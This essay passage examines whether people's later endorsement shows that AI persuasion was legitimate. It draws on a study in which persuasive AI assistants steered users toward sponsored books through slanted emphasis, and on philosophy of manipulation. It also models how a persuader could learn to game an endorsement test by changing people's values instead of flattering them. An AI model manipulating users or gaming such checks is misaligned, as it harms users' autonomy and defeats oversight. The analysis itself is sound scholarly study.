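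The identification score is the share of the books a person named as favoured that were in fact sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and this was the main reason for low scores. Among people who did notice bias in the ordinary persuasive assistant, the average score was 80%. The figures for the labelled group may understate what people understood, since the question was about "bias", and someone who has seen an open label might not call it that.

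The assistants rarely lied. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and gave more warnings about the others. Those warnings, and flat descriptions of the other books, were the tactics most closely associated with success, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not vary the tactics. The assistants' method was much the same as the slanted truths in version 2 of the farm sale.

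### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. Salvi and colleagues then told them what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. (A practical problem later forced the researchers to pay out the price of the book instead of sending it, but nobody knew this at the time.)

| What people used | Kept the book before disclosure | Kept it after | Switched from the book to $1 |
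|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 of 133 |
| Neutral assistant | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 of 122 |
| Persuasive assistant | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 of 152 |
| Persuasive assistant with labels and warning | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 of 155 |
| Persuasive assistant hiding its aim | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 of 154 |

A few people also switched from the dollar to the book. Overall, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group.

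On a favourable reading, most of the choices passed the test. Before the disclosure, people who had faced a persuasive assistant kept their books at least as often as the others did. Afterwards, 84% of those who had kept a book still wanted it. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced genuine conviction. They argue that many people would have taken the cash if the assistants had merely pushed them into choices they did not care for.

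The sceptical reading is that people had little to regret. All five books matched the person's request and came from lists of readers' favourites, and sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored book was often about as good as the others. Few people cared much about the book they had picked, either. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet more than 60% of people in every group preferred $1 to their book before they had heard anything about sponsorship. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the cash.

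The study also offered people the wrong alternative, a dollar in place of their book. A person might resent the assistant, wish she had chosen another of the five books, and still prefer the book she had to a dollar. Similarly, if someone told the farm's owner about the buyer's flattery and then asked whether she would swap her £0.8m for £0.1m, she would say no, but that would not show that she was content to have sold. A proper endorsement test would have let people exchange their book for one of the others.

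The figures also include people who did not choose sponsored books and so had no reason to feel tricked. With the ordinary persuasive assistant, 61% of people chose a sponsored book. If the same share of the 152 who kept theirs had chosen one, about 93 of them had a sponsored book. If all 26 who switched were among those 93, then 28% of that group changed their minds, compared with 17% of keepers overall.

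But some people apparently withdrew for reasons unrelated to any influence on their choice. The neutral assistant raised the share choosing sponsored books only about 7 points above chance, but 11% of the people who had kept a book gave it up when they learned about the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to reactance, the urge to push back when one feels manipulated, and people can feel manipulated by a tactic that had no effect on them.

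The design favours the sceptical reading, because the dollar measured how much people valued having a book, while the assistants had mostly changed which book they had.

### People whose values someone else has rewritten

Higher stakes and a better alternative would improve the experiment, but they would not answer the main objection to the test. A persuader that changes what a person cares about also changes the standards by which she will later judge its methods, whereas the assistants in the experiment changed what people thought of some books.

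Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, describes a woman who became exceptionally kind through hard work. One night, without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. She has no reservations about what she does, and might well be grateful for the procedure if someone explained it to her. Yet it is hard to hold her responsible, and just as hard to believe that a contract she signed that morning would bind the woman she was the night before.

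Frankfurt accepted the consequence, writing that if someone wholeheartedly endorses a desire that fits with the rest of his mind, then for the purposes of responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, notes that people on opposite sides of the free-will debate mostly share the intuition that brainwashing makes a person unfree, but explain it differently. Those who think free will is incompatible with determinism say that the victim lacks ultimate control over her actions. Many of their opponents say that the manipulation has damaged her ability to reason and choose. Neither explanation helps much with version 5 of the farm sale, in which the buyer talks to the owner for months until she no longer wants to farm. She may have as much ultimate control as anyone else whose wishes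 have outside causes, and she can reason as well as ever.

Christman's theory is more relevant here, because it asks the person to reflect on the history of her desire. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, adds that her endorsement does not count if she gave it under conditions that effectively prevent reflection. This would exclude endorsements from cult members who are kept exhausted. But the buyer in version 5 could leave the owner free to reflect as long as she liked. She would read the transcripts, see that the buyer had steered her away from farming, and conclude that it had done her a favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the general worry that a manipulated person's judgement of her own desires may be as tainted as the desires. Asking her to assess that judgement doesn't solve the problem, because her assessment may be tainted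 too.

Mele offers a condition based on history alone. He argues that a person is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, changed them suddenly and radically, so that the action now attracted her.
4. Because of the change, she could not bring herself to do otherwise, or could do so only through other values that the manipulators had also implanted.

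The killer's values meet this condition, but version 5 does not, because the buyer took months and the owner's old values never ruled out selling, since she would have taken any price above £1m. That does not settle the matter in the buyer's favour, because Mele does not claim that everyone outside the condition is responsible. In one of his examples, manipulators give a badly behaved small boy, Mike, kind values overnight, and Mike then helps a playmate. Mike is too young to have had long-standing values, so the condition does not apply to him. Mele still doubts that Mike deserves credit, because the manipulators implanted the values and he would have had no chance of acting kindly without them.

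The same reasoning fits the owner fairly well, since she would almost certainly not have sold for £0.8m without the buyer's months of talk. But it might also fit a woman who gave up farming after a year of conversation with an old friend. If the buyer manipulated the owner, that is the difference between the two cases. So in version 5 the endorsement test has lost its main attraction, because it still requires a definition of manipulation.

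### A buyer that prepares for the test

The problem would get worse if courts adopted the test. Suppose a buyer can either flatter owners or slowly change what they want. Flattery gets 90% of owners to sign, but half of those withdraw when they learn about it. The slower method gets only 60% to sign, but just 5% of those withdraw.

| Method | Sales if owners cannot withdraw | Sales if owners can withdraw after disclosure |
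|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 90% | 0.90 × 0.50 = 45% |
| Changing what owners want | 60% | 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. The buyer does better with flattery when there is no test, but adding the test makes it more profitable to change what owners want, which is a more serious interference and harder to detect. A buyer that learned by trial and error would make this switch without anyone planning it.

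The test is therefore more useful when the owner rejects the sale than when she approves it. Rejection is a reason to let her undo the sale, but it doesn't prove that the buyer wronged her, since reactance or ordinary regret could also explain it. Approval is some evidence that her choice was free if the buyer changed only her beliefs or her mood, as in versions 2 to 4, because she can still judge the sale by her old wishes. It is little evidence if the buyer had the time and skill to change those wishes too.

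### Asking her earlier self

An obvious fix is to use the owner's judgement from before the buyer approached her. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes remarks that a brainwashed person would by definition be happy in hindsight to have been brainwashed, so the judgement should be made beforehand.

It would be better to ask the earlier self whether she accepts the method of persuasion than whether she would sell for £0.8m. She would refuse to sell in version 1 as well, because she has not yet seen the flood records, so letting her veto the sale would rule out any change of mind that came from learning something. If asked about the method, she could agree in advance to let complete records influence her and refuse to let a buyer spend six months working on her attachment to the farm.

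Her answer would then depend on how someone described the method. She might agree to long talks with a well-informed and sympathetic companion, but refuse if she heard that the companion would be warm whenever she complained about farming and cool whenever she praised it. Both descriptions could be true of the same conversations, and the buyer would be better than anyone at choosing which one to give her. Most people also never record such preferences, so the only evidence afterwards may be her own memory, and she will have changed by then.

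The earlier self is not always the better judge either. The owner may have loved farming because her father raised her to, which is an influence she also did not choose. Many people at fifty are glad to have left behind what they wanted at twenty. Mele avoids part of this difficulty by requiring that the person was responsible for her old values, but a court would find it hard to establish how far the owner had shaped her own love of farming.

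### Asking after time away, or after reflection alone

Another way to fix the test is to ask the owner whether she stands by the sale only after she has spent time away from the buyer, which would expose influence that fades. The effect of AI persuasion on political views mostly faded within ten months, so an owner who wanted to sell because of a few conversations with an AI might well want her farm back by then. Salvi and colleagues asked people to choose again in the same sitting, which left no time for the influence to fade.

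But the effects of six months of companionship may last much longer than those of a 14-minute chat about politics. Acting on her new wish also changes the owner's life. A year after the sale she may have a flat in town, new friends and no cattle to worry about, and she will approve of the sale partly because going back would now be painful. In any case, how long a wish lasts is a poor guide to whether it was freely formed. Someone who took up running because of a friend may stop when the friend moves away, though the friend never manipulated her, and successful indoctrination can last for life.

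The most ambitious repair is to ask what the owner would conclude if she reflected alone, with unlimited time and in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he wonders whether people would stay sane through endless reflection and how many would end up with true beliefs. A more ordinary problem, which Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, is that theories based on self-reflection appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

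It is also unclear which version of the owner should do the reflecting. If she starts with the wishes she has after six months with the buyer, she may only work out their consequences. If she starts with her old wishes, this amounts to asking her earlier self, and it excludes the conversations through which people often discover what they want. And since nobody can reflect forever, someone would have to predict the result, and the buyer would probably have the most detailed model of her mind.
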